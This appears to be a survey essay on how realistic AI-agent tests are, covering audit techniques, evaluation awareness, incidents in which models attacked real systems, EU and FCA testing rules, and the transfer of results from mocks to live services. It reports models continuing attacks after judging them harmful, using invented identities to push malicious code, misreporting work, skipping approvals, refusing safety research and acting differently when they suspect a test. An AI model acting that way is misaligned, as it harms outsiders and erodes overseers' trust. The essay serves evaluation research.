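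Souly and colleagues argue that clues that the setting is artificial distort test results less than they seem to. If a request would make the agent just as suspicious in real work, that suspicion creates no gap between the test and real use. This is right, but testers often want to know about requests that the agent has seldom met in real use, and nobody has measured how suspicious those requests make it there.

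In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that it described as concerning. It also refused twice during the researchers' own work, which gave them an unplanned check on its real conduct. One of those refusals came when a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show that the refusals also happened outside tests.

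### Making a test harder to recognise

Souly and colleagues and Ahlqvist and colleagues both built on Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. In a Petri audit, a language model called the auditor follows a short instruction about what to test and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the auditor more realistic, including a filter that scores each of the auditor's moves and sends it back for revision if the score is too low.

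Ahlqvist and colleagues use the model under test as the critic. Their method, critique refinement, works as follows.

1. The auditor drafts its next move, such as a user's message or a tool's response.
2. A copy of the model under test reads the draft and explains what would make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the model compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one, which can then go through another round.
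5. In the main setup, four drafts each go through two rounds, and a knockout between them decides which one the auditor uses.

A second technique for coding agents was to run each model inside its maker's real harness (Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI) instead of an imitation, and to intercept the traffic between harness and model. The system prompt, tool definitions and reminders were therefore authentic, but the auditor still wrote the tools' responses.

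| Realism win rate | Ordinary audits | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audits | Coding audits in the real harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The two techniques together gave the highest win rate for every model in the coding audits. But the real harness alone gave statistically significant gains only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and every win rate in the table is far below 50%.

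Part of the remaining gap comes from the tasks. The general audits concerned misconduct, while the real transcripts were ordinary conversations from the WildChat collection. To remove this difference, the researchers started audits from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with its original session. The best single technique still reached less than 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had found near-chance recognition on ordinary coding tasks, but with older models and a somewhat different comparison. Better models may be better at spotting a simulated environment, in which case a test that passes a realism check now may fail it with later models.

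The gains may come partly from fitting the drafts to the judge, because copies of the same model criticised the drafts, chose between them and judged the final transcripts. Unprompted remarks about testing are a more independent check because two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored them. With critique refinement, these remarks became less frequent in all four models, although GPT-5.5 had made few to begin with. The real harness alone did not reduce them.

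As the auditor's moves became more natural, the audits drifted away from what they were supposed to test, especially when GPT-5.5 wrote the critiques. Its critiques addressed the audit's purpose about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's. When similar computing power was used for longer audits with several attempts, the worst attempt from each audit revealed more misconduct than critique refinement did, but was less realistic. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can be provoked into misconduct at all may reasonably prefer the longer audits.

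### Realistic audits found different misconduct

When critique refinement made the audits more realistic, Petri's overall score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. The kinds of misconduct also changed.

In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst scores came largely from drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no human to turn to. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 reported its concerns through normal channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused when a harmful purpose was stated openly in an ordinary audit, but often went along when the harm was part of routine work, even after it had noted the problem in its reasoning. In long tasks, Opus 4.8 sometimes reported work it had not done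 or skipped a required approval.

Critique refinement changed the requests themselves as well as their realism, so the experiment can't show that the models misbehaved because they no longer suspected a test. The refund agent could treat a customer who asks outright for help with fraud differently from one who slips a false claim into a long complaint, without considering whether it was being tested. The result is better evidence that blatant scenarios miss the subtler misconduct that can arise in ordinary work.

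### Experiments that change the evidence

The same difficulty affects any comparison of runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that awareness seemed to influence a model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays. *Value Leakage* found less bias in answers whose reasoning mentioned an evaluation. But an outrageous request may both make an agent suspicious and be easy to refuse, so suspicion and refusal would occur together even if suspicion had no effect on conduct.

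*Value Leakage* therefore also ran an experiment, repeating one of its tasks with a note at the start of every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. With the note, the models mentioned evaluation more often and showed much less bias. Because the task was otherwise the same, this is much stronger evidence that awareness can change behaviour.

The paper also infers that hidden awareness probably didn't cause the original bias, because telling a model what it already knew should have made no difference. This is less certain, since a model might have vaguely suspected a test until the note confirmed it. The note may also have worked partly as an instruction to be careful. An agent that becomes more careful when told it is being tested might not do so when it merely notices odd-looking order numbers.

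UK AISI has run a larger experiment in the opposite direction, adding evidence that the setting was real. It followed a July 2026 test of hacking ability in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software maintainer who was not part of the exercise. The model had described the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to a point just before a harmful step and edited the summary that the model carried forward from its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the network was live. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could do no harm. Separately, they asked copies of the model with the same summary whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

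After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, including all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

A tester who relied on the model's answers would have expected the attacks to stop after a few additions. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued an attack that they had said would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their conduct.

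The experiment changes what a model has reason to believe, but the model may not actually believe it. The edited summary described a live network, but the tools were simulated, and a model might have noticed. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because it so often remarked that the setting was simulated. Even so, a reasonable belief that nobody would be hurt does not easily explain Mythos 5's results. When asked, it gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, for example that the system clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers classified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

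The two experiments show that awareness changes conduct in some cases but not in others. A single sentence greatly reduced bias in one task, while 16 pieces of evidence did not stop Mythos 5 in another. So a tester has to measure b₁ − b₀ for the agent and the act in question.

### Two suspicions that push in opposite directions

An agent may suspect that the services around it are simulated or that someone is examining its conduct, and it can suspect one without the other. For example, an agent in a hacking exercise may correctly assume that its targets are simulated but still think that the tester cares only about its skill. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that suspecting a simulation can make a test overstate misconduct, because the harm seems unreal to the agent, while suspecting an examination of its conduct can make the test understate misconduct, because the agent behaves well for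 the examiner.

Researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. They recorded how often each model tried to complete an attack on an outsider instead, and how often it mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs and mentioned a possible test in only 2%. Later Anthropic models almost never did so (1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5), but they were also much more likely to suspect a test. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement is due to better conduct and how much to the models recognizing the test.

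GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 32% of runs, but stated in 89% that its tools' responses were fabricated. It was right, and it might have acted differently on a real network. The attacks still broke its instructions, which specified the target it was allowed to attack, so the researchers advise testers not to dismiss misconduct just because the model called its setting a simulation. They also cite OpenAI's finding that models made such remarks in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real, which means that v in the formula is not zero.

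### Why behaviour tests suffer more than ability tests

An agent that recognises a test usually still has to solve the problems in it. GPT-5.2 almost always identified the conventional tests, which included ability tests in mathematics and programming, but Williams and colleagues detected no remarks about alignment tests in those runs. Since ability means the agent's best performance across setups, a tester can even tell the agent that it is being tested and ask it to do its best.

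A behaviour test measures what an agent chooses to do, and the agent may choose differently if it recognises the test. Taking the best result or adding runs doesn't correct this. If the refund agent checks every customer's identity because it suspects a test, even 10,000 runs will only show how it behaves when it suspects one.

Ability tests can also be unreliable if an agent recognises that the setting is artificial and has a reason to hide its ability, or refuses to take part. It might deliberately fail if it expects a high score to delay its release or lead to tighter restrictions. Signs that the setting is artificial can also cause failures without any such strategy, as when an authentication warning in ClawsBench led GPT-5.4 to refuse runs.

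Cheating can inflate an ability score. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. An agent can cheat without considering whether it is being tested, for example because it treats any route to the result as acceptable, but recognising a test gives it more reason to look for the answer key.

A shop can check its own agent by running the same refund cases in two versions, one with the most realistic stand-ins it has and one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User 7". If the agent skips the identity check more often in one version, its behaviour depends on how real the setting looks, and the shop should not use either rate to predict how often it will skip the check with real customers. If the rates match, the result is less informative, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

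### When an agent takes a real system for a test

The opposite mistake can do direct harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four runs.

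In each run, the model's exercise was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computers. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the exercises. The prompt set no limits on where the model could search.

Six in 141,006 is about 0.004%, but most of the exercises gave the model no reason to look beyond its fictional target, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models attack real systems when they can. Similarly, if the refund agent seldom reaches the payment step, we can't tell much from a low overall rate about what it does at that step.

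The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Anthropic later reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, which considerably changed the findings.

| Model | What it did in the incident | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and continued; in two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |
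| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted that its actions would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Stronger signs of reality made it admit possible harm more often but barely changed its conduct, until the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | Concluded late in the run that its target was real, and stopped | Continued the attack in most reruns |

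In July, Anthropic observed that only the newest of the three models had stopped unprompted, which would fit a pattern of more advanced models behaving better. But it cautioned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident. The models had faced different exercises, and two of them had only one run each. The reruns support this caution, since they suggest that the newest model stopped partly by luck.

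The July report also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had believed that everything they found was simulated. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also listed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as causes. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. For example, it had found that fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each response on its own, were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during its task.

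Anthropic and UK AISI disagree less than their results might suggest about whether evidence can stop Mythos 5, because they studied different incidents and added different evidence, and the model ignored much of it in both cases. The rates from their simulated versions differ more. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs of Anthropic's re-creation, while UK AISI found rates of 1% or less for the same models in its exercises. A model could succeed in Anthropic's re-creation only by going outside the permitted scope. In every run where the two models took severely harmful actions there, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do on a real network.

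The incidents also show the danger of telling an agent that nothing it does is real. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. For the refund agent, the instruction "all payments here are simulated" is dangerous if someone leaves the real payment provider connected. "Refund only the orders on this list" limits the damage whether or not the payments are real. But an instruction alone is not enough, since Mythos 5 ignored an explicit prohibition in 3 of 25 runs. The test environment also has to block the agent from reaching anything the tester does not want it to change.

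## What does restricted access to a real system add?

Testers can block an agent's most dangerous actions without replacing the whole system with stand-ins. The refund agent might be allowed to read the shop's actual orders but not to pay anyone, or it might pay real customers while a member of staff watches. Each restriction protects somebody but also removes something from the test.

| Form of access | What is real | What is missing | What the results can support |
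|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's test account | The interface, the login and usually the checks on each call | Money, banks and customers | The agent can make valid calls and handle documented errors |
| Read-only rights | Current records, including their size and mess | The effects of acting | The agent can find facts and judge cases |
| Shadow or draft-only running | Current cases in their ordinary mix | Execution, or execution without a human check | How often the agent proposes something wrong |
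| Credentialed dataset or secure data room | Past records | The service and its users | The agent can interpret real records |
| Researcher access to platform data | Traces of what users and deployed systems did | Control over the agent | How often something happens in existing use |
| Supervised live trial | Nearly everything, for a few people | Rare cases and unsupervised use | How the agent behaves under supervision |

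### A provider's test account may be a mock

Some test accounts are ordinary accounts on the live service, such as a spare mailbox, that the tester fills with invented content. They run on the same software as everyone else's, so Li and colleagues could use real accounts to check the mocks in ClawsBench.

Other test accounts belong to a separate environment the provider built for developers. In a payment provider's test environment, no real money moves, so something has to stand in for the banks. Stripe, a payment company, publishes test card numbers that trigger set results, such as an approval or a decline for lack of funds. The decline comes from a rule attached to the card number, not from a bank checking a balance. Part of the test account is therefore a stub, written by the provider instead of the tester.

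The provider's stub is probably better than one the shop could write, because the provider knows its own error codes and can update the stub when the service changes. But it may leave out fraud checks, slow confirmations and payments that a bank reverses days later. If it confirms every refund immediately, the shop won't learn whether its agent issues a refund twice after a timeout. The tester can look for such differences by sending the same few harmless requests to the test environment and the live service, such as a look-up of an old payment, a request with a missing field, and a €1 refund to the shop's own card.

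### Reading without acting

Many services, including Gmail, let an account holder give a program read-only access. With the same kind of access to its order database, the shop could test whether its agent finds the right Mia Berg among three accounts and correctly decides whether she is owed a refund. Staff would have to work out the right answers for a sample of cases.

A read-only test can catch a wrong decision about an order, but it can't show how the agent handles the results of its decisions, because those decisions don't change the service's state. If the agent really paid the €60, the ledger would change, the warehouse might expect a return, and the customer would receive an automatic message and perhaps reply to it. The agent might then forget it had paid and pay again, which a read-only test can't catch because the first payment never happens.

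Read-only access can still reveal some of an agent's behaviour. The agent may open records it doesn't need, or look for another login when it is denied permission. Read-only access can also cause harm if the agent can send information out. A web search that includes a customer's name discloses it, just as an email would, so the tester should check every outgoing connection before calling a setup read-only.

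### Proposals that nobody carries out

In shadow running, the agent works on current cases alongside the staff, and the software records the actions the agent would have taken but doesn't carry them out. In draft-only running, staff see each proposed action and decide whether to carry it out.

Shadow running is a good way to measure decisions because the cases arrive in their ordinary mix. However, agreement with the staff is not the same as being right. Suppose the shop shadows 10,000 refund requests, and the agent and the staff disagree on 300. A reviewer reads all 300 and finds the agent wrong in 120. The reviewer also reads a random 300 of the 9,700 cases where they agreed, and finds that both were wrong in three. The estimated number of errors by the agent is

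120 + (3/300) × 9,700 = 217,

or about 2.2% of all requests. Nearly half of these are errors that the staff made too, which a simple comparison with the staff's decisions would have missed. Three errors is a small basis for that estimate, so the shop should review more of the agreed cases before relying on it.

The harness must also respond when the agent calls the payment service. If it returns "refund accepted", it is acting as a mock, and an agent that checks the ledger will find no refund. The agent may then try again or treat the system as broken. If the harness returns "proposal recorded", the response is true, but it reveals that the decision has no immediate effect, so the agent may take less care, or more. Either way, the run can become unrealistic after the first proposed action. As with replayed conversations, the customer's answers also stop fitting once the agent would have asked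 a different question.

Draft-only running avoids some of these problems because approved proposals have real effects. But the outcome then depends on both the agent and the reviewer, so it doesn't show what the agent would do without review. If staff approve 99% of drafts, the drafts may be excellent, or the staff may have stopped reading them. The shop can check whether staff are reading by occasionally inserting a draft with a known error, such as a refund for the wrong order, and blocking its execution even if it is approved.

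### Real records behind a locked door

Outsiders can sometimes get access to real records under strict conditions. PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, releases some hospital records only to people who have completed training and signed a data-use agreement. In a secure data room, the records never leave the owner's computers, and the researcher takes out only approved results. This rule can exclude an agent whose model runs on another company's servers, because every record the agent reads would be sent to those servers. The tester may then have to use a model that can run inside the room, which doesn't help if the aim is to test the excluded model.

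These datasets are good for testing whether an agent can find a diagnosis in an incomplete chart or spot two contradictory entries. They don't show whether the agent would order the wrong drug or ignore a nurse who objected, because they don't give it a working hospital to act in.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, provides another source of records. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain non-public data from very large platforms and search engines. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or what platforms do about them. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A shop couldn't use this route to prepare its refund agent for release. There is a separate route to data that is already public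 on a platform.

Platform data could help show how an AI assistant already built into a large platform affects its users. The data would be evidence about behaviour in real use, but the researcher couldn't change the assistant's instructions or repeat a case, so it would often be hard to say what caused a change.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, makes the EU's AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems built into very large platforms. This supervision is to start from the platforms' own risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act.

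### When EU law lets real data replace synthetic data

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They moved one of the Act's rules on real data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and widened it. The rule lets developers of high-risk AI systems, including some systems for law enforcement and border control, use sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. They may do this only as far as is strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively. The new article extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

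Anyone who relies on Article 4a must record why other data would not have been enough. They must also restrict access, withhold the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period has ended.

Article 59 applies a similar test to personal data that an organisation collected for some other purpose. It covers work inside a regulatory sandbox, which is a programme in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the amended Act, gives ten conditions, all of which a project must meet. The most important for testers are these:

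- the system serves a substantial public interest in an area such as health, the environment, energy, transport or public services;
- the developer needs the data to meet one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and can't do so effectively with anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data;
- the data stay in an isolated environment that only authorised people can enter;
- the processing leads to no measures or decisions that affect the people whose data it uses.

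The last condition in effect requires something like shadow running, in which the agent works on real data but its results have no real consequences. A hospital could test whether an agent finds missed diagnoses in real charts, but under this article it couldn't let the results change a patient's treatment.

Neither article specifies how much worse synthetic data must be before real data becomes permissible. A developer could make a reasonable case by testing on good synthetic records first and then showing which kinds of error they can't reproduce. A general preference for realism would not be enough. The refund agent would almost certainly fail the conditions of Article 59, because it serves a shop and is not a high-risk system. To test it on customers' orders, the shop would need a basis in ordinary data protection law, and Article 59 doesn't prevent the shop from relying on one.

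Every EU country must have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Participants remain liable for damage to others, but if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine them for breaching the AI Act.

### Trials on people outside a sandbox

Article 60 of the Act covers tests of high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. It originally applied to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and the amendments extended it to AI in a range of regulated products. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, with their own frameworks. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, the new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026.

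The developer must submit a test plan to the national authority that supervises AI products. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the developer can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit permission. A test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it once, for six more months, by explaining why the extension is needed. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the developer must report serious incidents.

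Some of these safeguards limit what the test can measure. Participants must normally give informed consent, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason. People who agree to use an experimental agent may be more patient or better with computers than those who decline, and they may be more alert to its mistakes because they know about the test. If customers annoyed by the agent withdraw and have their data deleted, the remaining records will make its service look better than it was.

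The developer must also be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. This sensibly protects people, but it means that a lawful trial provides little evidence about actions that nobody can undo. The tester still needs a mock or a simulation for those actions, however realistic the rest of the trial is.

Article 60's conditions wouldn't apply to the refund agent, but they would be a good basis for the shop's own trial. Staff might approve the first 50 payments, then let the agent make refunds of up to €100 for customers who have agreed to take part, with a human checking each one the same day. If the agent sends money to the wrong person, the shop can cover the loss.

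### The British regulator's sandbox and its live tests

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, runs one programme for early experiments and another for tests with real customers. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for firms in what the FCA calls the discovery and experiment phase. The chipmaker Nvidia is a partner, and EuropaWire lists synthetic data among the announcement's subjects. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use AI in live markets. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that its second round takes place in a controlled live-market setting with real customers.

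The live programme is small. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Feedback Statement 25/5* (2025) describes a plan for two groups of about five to ten firms each, with the first starting work in October 2025. The first group included seven named firms, among them NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) chose eight firms for the second group, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, and testing began in April 2026. Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both groups. The second group's uses range from help with investments to checks for money laundering. Of these uses, agentic payments is the closest to the refund agent's work.

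The two programmes suit different questions. A firm can use synthetic transactions to test whether its payment agent selects the right account and enters the right amount. It needs real customers to test whether people understand what the agent is about to do with their money and notice when the agent misunderstands them. Firms in the live programme get tailored support from the FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI systems. That should make the trials safer, but it also means the results come from firms that had expert help.

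The FCA has not yet published a direct comparison, which would put the same agents through both programmes and report how their error rates changed. It will publish its evaluation of the live programme in the first quarter of 2027. In October 2026, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from both programmes. It has 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The case studies also draw on supervision, a survey and other work with firms, so they can't show which lessons required live customers.

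One case shows the value of asking real people. A firm that used AI to improve its replies to complaints first tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* contrasts this with other firms that assumed their AI's output was clear without checking whether different groups of customers understood it. Testing the wording needed people but no live complaints, so it was cheaper and safer than a full trial. The FCA also found firms that had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, which left nobody with a clear route for raising problems. A test on substitutes is unlikely to uncover this failure, because it lies in the firm rather than the agent.

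### The price of an open connection

Making cybersecurity tests more realistic can create risks. In August 2026, UK AISI's *Incident Report* described 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, the institute had given the agents internet access and, with the developers' agreement, switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests.

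In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to put malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to persuade its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions, but it had to notify the people affected and work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind.

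Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such action in 44 runs. These figures shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary use, because the filters were off, the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The runs also affected each other, because testers can't reset the internet between runs as they can a mock. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used its accounts and files.

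The open connection revealed behaviour that a closed exercise could not have shown, because there would have been no outsiders to deceive. AISI says it had never before seen these risks so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It couldn't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and Järviniemi and colleagues later reran the decisions with simulated tools partly to find out.

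But the agents needed much less access than they had. The institute had opened the connection so they could download software for the task. A list of approved download sites might have allowed this without letting them contact strangers. Unlike Anthropic in its July incidents, the institute knew the connection was open, but it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised actions, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute now plans to justify internet access for each test, limit which addresses agents can reach, and monitor runs as they happen.

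Article 60 didn't apply to these runs, but they lacked two safeguards it requires. The people the agents contacted had not agreed to take part, and nobody was watching closely enough to intervene in time.

### Who chooses the testers and who can publish

Access to a real system usually depends on its owner, who may have an interest in the result. UK AISI could switch off the safety filters only because the developers trusted it as a testing partner. An evaluator without that status would have had to test the public versions, and might have reached a different conclusion about the same models. A test on a real system can also break a third party's rules. GitHub, which had no part in the test, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

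Selection also affects which systems get tested, because firms apply to the FCA's live programme and the FCA chooses among them. A bank that is careless with AI is less likely to apply, so good results from participants wouldn't show that banks in general use AI safely. The EU requires its sandboxes to have transparent and fair selection criteria, but developers still decide whether to apply, and they agree the test plan with the authority.

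Publication rules can keep unfavourable results private. When a developer leaves an EU sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. The developer can use it as evidence of compliance, and the authorities that check AI products must take it positively into account. But the public can see the report only if both the developer and the authority explicitly agree. Authorities must publish annual reports or abstracts that cover incidents and lessons, so some information about failures should become public, though it may not reveal which system failed or how often. By contrast, researchers receive non-public data under the Digital Services Act only after they commit to publishing their findings.

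An organisation that investigates its own test has a similar conflict of interest. UK AISI published its account and says it intends to have METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, review the incident independently. At the time of the report, the two were still deciding what the review would cover, which will determine how useful it is.

Even an independent trial with full publication rights may be too small to reveal a rare fault. Combining the FCA's trials wouldn't solve this, because testers can learn little about one firm's credit advice from a fault in a bank's payment agent. A small live trial is better at revealing unexpected problems, which the tester can then reproduce many times on a mock. To help others use these findings, the shop and its payment provider should agree before the trial to publish the number of cases, the faults and the human interventions, whatever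 the result.

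## How well do results on substitutes predict results on live systems?

A live trial small enough to be safe can't replace thousands of runs on a mock, so most of what the shop knows about its refund agent will still come from substitutes. How far it can rely on them depends on the transfer gap, which is the difference between a result on a substitute and the result on the live system. If M is the agent's success rate on the mock and L its success rate on the live service, the gap is

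G = L − M.

An agent that succeeds in 82% of mock runs and 73% of live runs has a gap of −9 percentage points (73 − 82). The same formula works for the rate of a bad act, such as refunding without an identity check. For bad acts, a positive gap is the dangerous one, because it means the agent misbehaves more often in live use than in the test.

### Scores, rankings and failures

A tester can compare a substitute with the live system on the scores agents get, how the agents rank, and which tasks each agent fails and why. A substitute can match the live system on one of these but not on another.

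A ranking can hold even if every score is wrong. For two agents, A and B,

L_A − L_B = (M_A − M_B) + (G_A − G_B).

If the mock scores both agents ten points too high, the difference between them is still correct. Their order reverses only if the gaps between their mock and live scores differ by more than their mock scores do, so a large lead on the mock is more likely to hold on the live system than a small one. Two agents that score 80% and 79% on the mock could score 78% and 80% live, which reverses their order even though the mock is accurate to within two points for each.

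Scores can also match when the failures differ. Suppose the agent fails 20 of 100 refund cases in both settings. On the mock, it fails because the programmer left out a search method that the agent often uses. On the real service, it fails because logins expire halfway through. A developer who fixes every failure seen on the mock will not have fixed any that affect customers. Matching failures is the hardest check to pass, because if every agent fails on exactly the same tasks in both settings, the scores and the ranking must match too.

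### Research agents on the live and the frozen web

Few studies have run the same agents on matching tasks in both substitute and live systems. Tabassi and colleagues list predictive validity, or whether a test forecasts real-world performance, among the topics that need more research. Some studies cover only part of the question. For example, Zhou and colleagues compared human and simulated customers but used a single agent.

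Most of the direct comparisons involve research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. These agents only read, so testers can safely run them on the live web. In *DeepResearchGym*, Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) gave five such agents 1,000 questions from the logs of the search engine Bing. Each agent answered the questions once with its usual commercial search service and once with a fixed index of web pages captured in 2022. A language model scored each report's coverage by checking how many key points the report included from the pages that Bing users had clicked on.

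| Agent | Coverage with commercial search | Coverage with the frozen index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9% | 42.8% |
| Search-o1 | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Search-R1 | 5.5% | 5.0% |

Nine of the ten pairs of agents keep their order, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.8. The pair that swaps was almost tied with commercial search, and τ counts that swap as heavily as one between the best and worst agents. Robotics researchers use a measure that allows for this, the mean maximum rank violation, which *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends alongside ordinary correlations. For each agent i, the tester finds all the agents j that the substitute puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest live difference among them, and averages over the N agents:

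V = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Lᵢ − Lⱼ|, counting only the pairs in the wrong order.

For the five research agents, V is about 0.03 percentage points, so a tester who chose by the frozen index would have lost almost nothing. But the ranking held mainly because the agents' scores were far apart. The frozen index raised OpenDeepSearch's score by 10 points and Search-o1's by one, and such uneven gains could easily reorder agents with closer scores. Four of the five agents did better with the frozen index, perhaps because the clicked pages come from the same collection that the index covers.

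Agreement on single questions was weaker. The stronger agents' coverage scores correlated moderately to highly between the two settings, but scores for writing quality correlated less. Scores for whether the cited sources supported the report's claims correlated least, because an agent that finds different pages also makes different claims. A developer who wants to know why one report contained an unsupported claim therefore can't expect to reproduce the fault on the frozen index.

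*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen model configurations on 89 research tasks, using both the live web and stored pages, and reports that the agents performed comparably on the two. The substitute stays close to the original because it sends each query to the real search service and removes any search result for which it has no stored copy, so the order still follows the current web. The researchers also collected all their results within two months, before the stored pages could become badly out of date. These conditions favour agreement, which may weaken as the live web changes. The researchers could not connect commercial research products to the stored pages, so those products ran only on the live web.

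Similar scores on a substitute and a live system show that the substitute is a good stand-in only if the task uses it. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one small model on six benchmarks, first with a mock search service and then with a live one. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the model scored 54.3 with both. The paper treats this as evidence that the mock results are representative, but it also says that GPQA doesn't depend on search, so almost any mock would have given the same score. On the two benchmarks that rely most on search, scores were moderately lower with the live service, whose results were less relevant than the mock's stored documents. The paper also notes that benchmarks with high scores under the mock kept high scores live, but because it tested only one model, this doesn't show whether the mock would rank several models correctly.

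### Agents that fill in forms and use tools

There is less evidence about agents that change something. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained a web agent in a simulated web and then ran four versions of it in a real browser. To pass, the agent had to submit a form with the right values, leave protected fields alone, avoid forbidden buttons, and review the form first where the task required it. Training raised the success rate by 20 to 27 percentage points on each of three skills, so what the agent learned in simulation carried over to real software. The gain was 12.6 points on full-length forms and 25.0 on short ones. The browser displayed pages that the researchers had generated, so the study did not test whether the gains carry over to live websites.

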